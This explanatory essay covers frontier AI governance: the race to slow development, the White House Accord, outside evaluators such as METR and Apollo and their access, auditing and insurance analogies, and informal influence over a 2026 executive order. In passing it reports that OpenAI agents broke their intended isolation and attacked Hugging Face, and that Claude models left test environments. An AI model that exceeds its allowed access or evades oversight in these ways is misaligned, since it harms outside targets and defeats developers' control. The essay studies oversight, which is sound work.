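Amodei made the promise about evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that asked the whole industry to slow down. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and in the Hugging Face incident a group of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

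He proposed three steps. Each company would admit permanent outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first, which does not require it to slow down.

A simple game shows why. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers are invented and rate how good each outcome is for a company, counting both profit and safety. A's number comes first.

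| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had slowed.

If a law imposed a 2-point penalty on any company that raced, A would then do better by slowing, whatever B did. When B slowed, A would get 3 by slowing and 2 by racing. When B raced, A would get 0 by slowing and −1 by racing. In this example, any penalty above 1 point is enough to make slowing the better choice, as long as the companies expect to pay it.

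Amodei's public position suggests a slightly different game, in which a company would prefer to slow down if it knew its rival would too. Suppose winning the race alone were worth 2 instead of 4, because the winner would also face the danger. A would then slow down if it trusted B to do the same, and race otherwise. Here the companies mainly need reliable information about each other, which embedded evaluators could provide. Rivals with much less trust have obtained such information before. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

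Whether companies keep their safety promises depends heavily on the payoffs they face. In the original game, a company would still gain by breaking its promise, even though evaluators could report it. Outsiders can't determine the actual payoffs from an executive's essay, and they probably differ between companies.

The table also exaggerates the problem, because companies can slow down partially and a promise can sometimes benefit the company that makes it. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practices. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this account. Mowshowitz objects that this strategy also speeds up the race, because Anthropic has to stay near the front for its example to matter.

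The heads of rival companies backed Amodei's call, but the governments that could have imposed a penalty did not support it. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

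### The White House Accord

Trump was more willing to support controls inside companies. On 29 September, he and six companies signed an accord that combines internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The controls should cover models' abilities in cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and the possibility that models will break into computer systems in unintended ways.

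The Accord has no legal force. National Law Review notes that it sets no qualifications for auditors, does not require companies to publish audit results, and does not say what a board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. It does suggest that Congress might later turn the steps into law.

On 3 December the companies agreed to a timetable. By 31 December 2026 each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committees meet to review compliance, CNA reports.

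These deadlines will show whether the companies can keep an administrative promise, but little about whether they will accept a loss, since nothing in the Accord requires anyone to delay a model. An auditor's first bad report would be a better test, but the public may never see the report.

### Whether consumer law could enforce a promise

A voluntary promise may still have legal effects once a company makes it publicly. The Cato Institute discusses the argument that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, could punish companies that break the Accord.

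The FTC can act against deception, meaning a claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If Larch's developer told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when it had hired nobody, the FTC would have a fairly strong case. If the developer had promised "robust" controls and its controls were mediocre, the case would be much weaker, because the FTC would have to show what "robust" meant to a reasonable customer. A promise to "aim" for something is even harder to prove false.

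The penalties also come slowly. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so it obtains an order and can seek large fines if the company later violates it. Facebook agreed to an order over its privacy promises. The order became final in 2012, and in 2019 the company paid $5 billion for violating it. A frontier developer could release many models in seven years.

Cato worries that nobody knows which sanctions the government would use or whether a good audit would protect a company. A new developer that had never signed also couldn't be punished for breaking a promise. And the president appoints the FTC's commissioners, so enforcement could depend on which companies he favoured.

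California can enforce safety promises more directly under SB 53, which lets the state sue a large developer that breaks its own published framework. Companies have responded by separating their legal promises from their broader ones. Anthropic deals with the California law in a separate compliance document, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that covers its duties under Californian and European law. OpenAI says its main framework includes practices beyond what the law requires.

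There may be good reasons for this, since statutes define risks in their own ways. But it means a court might enforce only the less ambitious document. Enforcement makes a company's promises more credible, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise less.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves after frightening accidents. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* argues that self-regulation is the best prospect for AI, and cites the legal scholar Aram Gavoor, who says companies adopt it partly to keep governments from intervening. This motive can produce serious restraint or only the appearance of it, as two American industries have shown.

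In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the main American chemical trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. For more than a decade after adopting the programme, the association did not require outside audits or expel companies for falling short of the codes.

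*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with non-members between 1987 and 1996. It used the toxic releases that plants had to report to the US federal government, adjusted for how harmful each chemical was. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that the programme attracted companies that wanted to benefit from its reputation, and that without sanctions it could not make them live up to that reputation.

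Later research complicates this result. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found in 2013 that members' plants had about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants, but in a separate study they found that membership greatly reduced accidents. This may be because accidents are expensive for the company itself, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If so, voluntary AI commitments should work better against failures that embarrass a developer than against risks that fall mostly on others.

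The nuclear industry set up a stricter system. In 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO does not publish the grades, but it reveals them to the industry's chief executives at a joint meeting, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

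*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) describes how INPO pressed the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve for years, with little success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a severe report on its management, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's criticism became much harder to ignore once a regulator had shown that it would shut a reactor.

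American reactors became more reliable after 1979, but regulation also tightened, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement was due to INPO. In this respect, the evidence that INPO succeeded is weaker than King and Lenox's evidence against Responsible Care, which included a comparison group.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Mostly the companies themselves | INPO staff and engineers from other operators | Auditors whom the companies hire |
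| Cost of failing | Almost none | Shame before other chief executives; dearer insurance | None specified |
| Government behind it | Regulators who did not enforce the codes | A regulator that can close a plant | No designated agency |

The Accord is closer to Responsible Care, and the standards authority that three of its signatories are planning would not change that unless it could impose sanctions. But one company's accident could turn the public against all AI developers, as it could with nuclear operators, which is the risk Rees's title refers to. The Hugging Face incident had a milder effect of this kind, prompting Anthropic to search its own records and Amodei to call for a slowdown.

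Most nuclear operators sold electricity in protected regional markets, so a company that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to another member of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). But an AI developer that holds back a model can lose customers to a competitor within days. An equivalent body for AI would need heavier penalties than INPO had, because its members would gain more by breaking the rules.

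## Can outside evaluators say no?

Amodei's plan for pacing AI and the White House Accord both rely on outsiders to check what the companies do. The small number of organisations now doing this work test models, read internal records and report their findings, which sometimes include that a company's case for safety is weak. No evaluator is known to have the legal or contractual power to hold back a frontier model for that reason. Usually the most an evaluator can do is tell the public, and some need the company's permission even for that.

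### The evaluators and their access

METR studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce, a non-profit, builds tools for finding bad behaviour in the records that AI agents leave. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which mostly works out how others should audit AI companies but has also run a test of its own.

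Most outside evaluators test a model shortly before its release, by sending questions to the developer's servers and studying the answers. Anthropic's testers have worked this way, with settings that stop the company from storing their prompts (Future of Life Institute, 2025). OpenAI has given some testers early versions of a model, versions with fewer safeguards, or the model's written reasoning. A tester who sees only the finished product can't easily tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or has merely learned to refuse.

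Evaluators rarely get enough time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine an Astra model but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Several evaluators have adopted a standard that says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its work and disclosed the shortfall. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

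Some tests also cost more than evaluators can pay. One tester wanted to know whether a model could exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He told Axios that testing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). A frontier company dismissed him and suggested that its model could look for flaws on the open internet.

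Even a well-funded test may come too late if it happens just before launch. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told Axios that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a company's own use of a model can do damage before then. In early 2026 METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2026) concluded that repeating this kind of company-wide review periodically was more promising than examining models one at a time on release.

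AVERI's own test, of Google's Gemini, was designed to keep both the evaluator's questions and the model's weights secret. A developer that sees the questions can train its next model to answer them, and an evaluator that holds the weights could leak them. AVERI and Google first approved the testing code together. The encrypted questions and the weights then went into a sealed part of Google's hardware, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers from its run. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The method protects the test very well, but the public learned almost nothing about this result.

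### What followed when METR objected

In May 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and framing, and because earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The review let readers compare Anthropic's argument with an informed criticism of it, but METR had no veto over the report or any model.

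An evaluator that can publish its findings can still have some influence over what a company writes. METR had earlier reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work, one dated 11 February and a revised one supplied on 3 March. METR (2026) wrote that it expected the public report to eventually resemble the March version, and that it would update its review if the final text differed in ways that mattered. Anthropic could have ignored this, but it would then have faced a second, less favorable review.

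The investigation of the Hugging Face incident was a harder test of the arrangement. In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, to investigate at its offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI chose the period they would examine, excluded earlier incidents, its own investigation process and its planned repairs, and could remove any non-public information from their report.

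OpenAI had planned for METR's team to spend two days on site. After the team raised questions about OpenAI's data in a first report and noted gaps in a second, OpenAI supplied more records and invited the team back twice, for a total of six days. METR therefore came close to setting conditions, probably because OpenAI wanted a credible report and METR would have had to publish the gaps. The team remained free to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important.

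METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. It says these concerns influenced some of its judgements about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and call on groups like METR for help.

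According to The Decoder, METR has said that, to be thorough, investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears, but the company would have to lend them a good deal of computing power and share its secrets. METR has since begun to investigate the cases in which Claude models left Anthropic's test environments.

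### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluation means placing outsiders inside a company, where they can follow a model's development and question the people responsible. OpenAI tried a small version from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices OpenAI issued to them never left the building. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not reveal on their own what OpenAI had removed from it. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

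In mid-September, soon after Amodei's essay, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already ran a joint business group to sell companies on Anthropic's AI tools. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of overlap in an open letter. Accenture staff may report what they find honestly, but their employer earns money when customers trust Claude.

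METR's later arrangement with Anthropic is stronger. Six of its researchers have company laptops, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic has given up its right to block what they publish and can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, describes this as the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval, while those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

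An evaluator's freedom to publish its conclusions is less useful if the evidence has to stay secret. One example is METR's autumn study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, conducted under older terms. METR could publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reposting of the study. METR acknowledged that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers advance, which is a reasonable concern for a company that says it wants to slow the AI race.

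On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo's team of six will spend four months checking claims about, for example, whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for undermining their developers, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge. The assessors receive what OpenAI thinks each evaluation needs, whereas an evaluator with an employee's level of access could investigate a suspicion in other parts of the company.

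These arrangements have improved what evaluators can learn and whom they can tell, but evaluators are still at the first step on the scale from being heard to being able to block.

| Evaluator | Access | What it can do if it objects | Hold over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's | Publish without consent and describe any redactions | Heard, in public |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, data and staff for four months | Publish two reports and explain how redactions affect them | Heard, in public |
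| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected internal resources | Report its findings | Heard |
| AVERI at Google | An encrypted test of Gemini | Send Google a confidential report | Heard, in private |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow reviews | Publish if Anthropic agrees | Heard, often in private |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Like an employee's | Report its findings, under rules that nobody has standardised | Heard |

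### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on company employees who will talk to them. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR "was my job".

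Balesni gave a similar account. He wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denied this. All three suspected that OpenAI had really fired them for their views on safety.

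OpenAI denied this. It said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. It did not say publicly what else the researchers had done.

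Outsiders can't tell who is right. Someone whose job was to talk to METR may have broken a disclosure rule while doing it, and OpenAI may also have enforced the rule more readily because he was a critic. But the dismissals could harm evaluation whoever is right. An employee who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal has a good reason to tell an evaluator less. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid the company would search their personal phones.

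The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to drop METR, but METR was among the four assessors OpenAI signed in November. Apollo's agreement only partly addresses a related problem. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way, though it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, but a written rule would protect staff better.

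### Who pays

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The $71 million is seven times the yearly budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre. But METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and has struggled to hire enough researchers. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed $800 billion to buying computing power, more than 11,000 times what METR raised.

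METR takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts free use of the companies' models, which came to about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation alone. In a report that NPR quotes, METR disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies, and that some people working on that evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Even if donors replaced the companies' financial support, METR would still depend on the companies for access to their unreleased models, so it would still have something to lose by offending them.

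Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest, because Anthropic pays for its evaluation work. Anthropic defended this as temporary while the field has no settled funding system, and said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, raised $40 million in August and will eventually have to earn a return on it. California enacted its own framework for verification organisations in September, but licensing an evaluator doesn't by itself change who pays it.

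### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on whether payment corrupts an audit comes from factories in western India. The state of Gujarat requires some of its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants choose and pay the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes an experiment in which the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

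For those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year of the two-year trial, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants carried on as before, and the researchers re-checked some of them too, to compare the two groups.

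Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but re-checks found that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly when the plant was not paying them, so the reform probably did not work merely by attracting better auditors.

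Pollution also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, so an honest report could lead to severe penalties for a plant that broke the rules. The trial is good evidence that independent auditors tell the truth more often. It is also evidence that honest reports change a company's behaviour, but the trial tested this only where the state could punish the company.

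The researchers tested the changes as a package, so nobody knows exactly how much each one contributed. Central payment would be the easiest to copy. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that would choose and pay evaluators, and rotate them after a set period. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million per company at the spending levels the paper cites. The fund would remove Accenture's problem, but METR would still depend on developers for access unless the fund could also require them to grant it.

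Random assignment is harder in frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many auditors with similar skills. There are perhaps five leading AI developers, and the organisation best able to test a model's knowledge of viruses may be useless for testing whether the model deceives its developer. Drawing at random from two or three qualified evaluators would still prevent a company from picking the most lenient one, but the evaluators and developers would soon all know each other.

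Re-checks transfer least well to AI, because evaluators have no agreed instrument. In Gujarat, a second team could put the same kind of probe in the same chimney. Suppose two teams each give Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, 20 attempts at a dangerous task. It succeeds 8 times for the first team and 11 times for the second, or 40 and 55 percent. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much such a gap varies by chance, is about 16 percentage points, so the fund can't tell from a 15-point gap whether the first team was lax. More attempts would reduce the noise, but the teams might also have prompted the model differently, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

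Re-checks could still catch cruder failings, such as an evaluator reporting a test it never ran or leaving out an alarming result. Developers would need to keep the tested version of the model and the full records, and could start now.

### Auditors whose signature counts

Financial auditors, who are also paid by their clients, have faced this problem for much longer. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which earned large consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and which overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, put independent directors in charge of hiring them, and created a public board to inspect their work.

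Companies still pay their auditors, with mixed results. The inspection board reported serious deficiencies in 39 percent of the audits it reviewed in its 2024 inspections, though it deliberately picks many of the riskier ones, and a deficient audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. There is also evidence that companies choose auditors to avoid unfavourable reports. In a 2000 study of British companies, Clive Lennox estimated that they would have received such reports more often if they had made the opposite choice about whether to change auditors.

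A financial auditor, unlike METR, can shut a company out of the public markets by refusing to approve its accounts. A company listed in the United States has to file audited accounts, and the SEC generally won't accept them if the auditor has concluded that they are materially misleading. In June 2020 EY refused to sign the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, because €1.9 billion was missing. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later. EY had approved its accounts for years before that, so an auditor with the power to refuse may still take a long time to use it.

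Outside AI evaluators have the same conflicts of interest as financial auditors, but their sign-off, unlike an auditor's, is not required. Accenture, for example, runs a joint business with Anthropic, a relationship that American securities rules would prohibit between an accounting firm and a company it audits. Requiring an evaluator's signature before every release would give evaluators the power to block releases. But because tests are still immature, a great deal would depend on judgements that another competent team might not share. Each developer would also have a much stronger motive to find an agreeable evaluator.

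### Insurers

An insurer is also paid by the clients it inspects, but it loses money when it overlooks a danger. This arrangement worked for steam boilers. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association grew into the TÜV inspection companies, which now test cars and medical devices.

Insurers have been more cautious about AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion of almost any use of AI for policies that protect directors and professionals. An ordinary policy may therefore no longer pay if a business's chatbot defames someone.

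Some specialist insurers cover AI risks that other policies leave out. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and pays if a system is less accurate than promised. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies through the Lloyd's market for losses caused by an AI tool's mistakes. It assesses the tool before insuring it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, offers up to $50 million of cover for AI agents, combined with a safety standard and regular testing. These insurers can set conditions for businesses that want their policies, which most evaluators can't do.

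Insurers have much less influence over frontier developers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure far lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims. No law requires a developer to hold a policy, so one that can do without insurance can ignore an insurer's conditions.

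The size of the possible losses also weakens an insurer's motive to investigate. If Larch caused $10 billion of damage and its developer had a $50 million policy, the insurer would pay for half of one percent of the damage. It would have good reason to prevent common accidents that fall within the policy's limit, but little financial reason to spend heavily on preventing a catastrophe far above it. Koivula and Tlaie think stronger liability laws would help, because a developer that expects to pay for harm has more reason to buy insurance and accept an insurer's tests. Ball's proposal to shield certified developers from some lawsuits would have the opposite effect, because an insurer doesn't have to worry about a claim if the victim can't sue.

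## How much is decided through personal access and informal advice?

Evaluators and insurers work under contracts and leave at least some record of what they did. People who influence decisions informally, with no official right to make them, may leave none. If such people settle important questions about frontier AI, reforms that only change what regulators can do will not affect that influence. Two decisions in 2026 are fairly good tests of whether this happens. In May, President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order, reportedly after private phone calls. In November, he pressed Nvidia's board to bring back its chief executive.

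### How outsiders detect informal influence

The strongest evidence comes from comparing drafts, which shows what changed between two dates but not who asked for the change. An official might cut a clause because a lobbyist called or because a government lawyer disliked it.

Leaks and interviews can reveal who was involved. But people who talk to reporters about a dispute often took part in it, and they may want to claim credit or shift blame. Several newspapers may also rely on the same two or three officials, so an account isn't much more reliable just because many outlets repeat it.

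Disclosure rules put some lobbying on the public record without anyone having to leak it. American companies report each quarter how much they spent on federal lobbying and on which issues, but they don't have to name the officials they contacted. Someone who spends less than a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying doesn't count as a lobbyist, so a chief executive can phone the president a few times a year without being listed as one. Legislators can ask for more information, as Senator Warren's office (2025) did in September 2025 when it asked David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, how many days he had worked in a post that limited his working days. Warren also objected that the White House had waived ethics rules so that he could keep investments in the industries he oversaw.

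The White House keeps its own records, but the public generally can't request a president's papers until five years after he leaves office. He can keep confidential advice closed for up to 12 years after leaving. Any papers about the May calls may therefore stay closed until 2034, or even 2041.

Timing is weaker evidence, although reporters often have little else. In July 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang asked Trump to let the company resume selling a chip in China, and within days Nvidia said the administration was changing course, according to The Telegraph India's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*. The meeting probably mattered, but the timing doesn't show how much, because a president talks to many people in the days before a decision.

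### The cancelled signing

The order was to set up the voluntary review of frontier models that the government later used as its framework. Officials had spent weeks negotiating the text and briefed the leading companies. Kahn (2026) writes in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, attended briefings that week and reportedly said he would not oppose the order.

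On Wednesday 20 May, the White House invited company leaders to a signing the next afternoon. It called the event off about three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already in the air, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Anonymous officials told several outlets that Sacks had phoned Trump shortly beforehand. He had reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become mandatory and slow American companies in their race with China. Trump gave reporters a similar reason, saying of America's lead over China, "I didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead" (Axios, *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026).

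The evidence about the other callers is weaker. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had helped to change Trump's mind. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Musk replied that the president "only spoke to me after declining to sign", and that Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Axios' sources said that all three men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Both the denials and Axios' account could be true if Trump decided before he spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg.

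Sacks's call may not have been decisive. One of Axios' sources said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation", in which case Sacks may only have given him an argument for what he already wanted. Politico reported that some chief executives couldn't attend and would have sent deputies, which would have spoiled the photograph. Semafor reported that Musk and others had also appealed to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. But *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times, reported that Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, told others Sacks had persuaded the president. Wiles was well placed to know, though her account is public only second-hand.

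### What changed between the drafts

Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* includes the full text of the May draft, so anyone can compare it with the order the White House published on 2 June. The two texts are mostly identical.

| Provision | Draft of May | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
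| Commerce Department's part in designing the review | Officials consult the head of its standards institute | Officials consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of the institute |
| Who decides which models are covered | Director of the NSA | Unchanged |
| How developers choose trusted partners | Together with the government | Unchanged |
| Mandatory licensing | Disclaimed | Disclaimed in the same words |

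Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who credited Sacks with the shorter window. The same source said that Sacks and an official at the National Economic Council had pushed for the language against mandatory licensing. That language was already in the May draft, so Sacks did not win it by stopping the ceremony, though he and the official may have won it earlier.

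Sacks probably shares credit for the shorter window. Technology companies had reportedly asked for 14 days. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that both Sacks and AI companies had complained about the 90 days. Executives at several of the largest AI firms had also told the administration that it could not put off an order forever. Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the plan over a weekend. Trump approved it on Monday 1 June, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone, because he felt industry would accept 30 days.

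The change in the Commerce Department's role attracted less attention. Kahn describes a fight between the department and the intelligence agencies over who should test models, so the new wording looks like a small gain for Commerce. No published account explains who asked for the change.

Whichever opponents of the order were responsible, they delayed it by 12 days, and the government's early access fell by two thirds. This helped the companies less than they might have hoped, because the government could still restrict their models without the order. Ten days after the signing, following a private warning from Amazon's chief executive, it used export controls to force Anthropic's models offline.

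### Advisers with and without a post

Sacks still had a formal advisory role in the government in May. Reuters reported that when he left his White House post he became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a federal advisory committee. Zuckerberg is also on the council, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026). Members can give advice but can't make decisions for the government. Federal law generally requires such committees to meet in public and open their papers, but it doesn't cover an individual member's call to the president.

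The Wall Street Journal reported that Sacks's firm owns stakes in Musk's SpaceX and many AI start-ups, and that some officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation. The stakes are a conflict of interest, but they don't prove his motive, since he may believe what he says about China.

Trump's callers prevailed again later in the summer. The Wall Street Journal found that Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk each told him they were concerned about Demis Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded standards body, partly because they feared it could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to set up the body, so the callers stopped the version of the plan in which a public authority would have overseen it.

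In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that Sacks and Huang continued to advise the president, so the appointment did not end the informal advice. The task force is supposed to manage the government's contacts with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, which could give some of them regular access to the government.

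### The president and Nvidia's board

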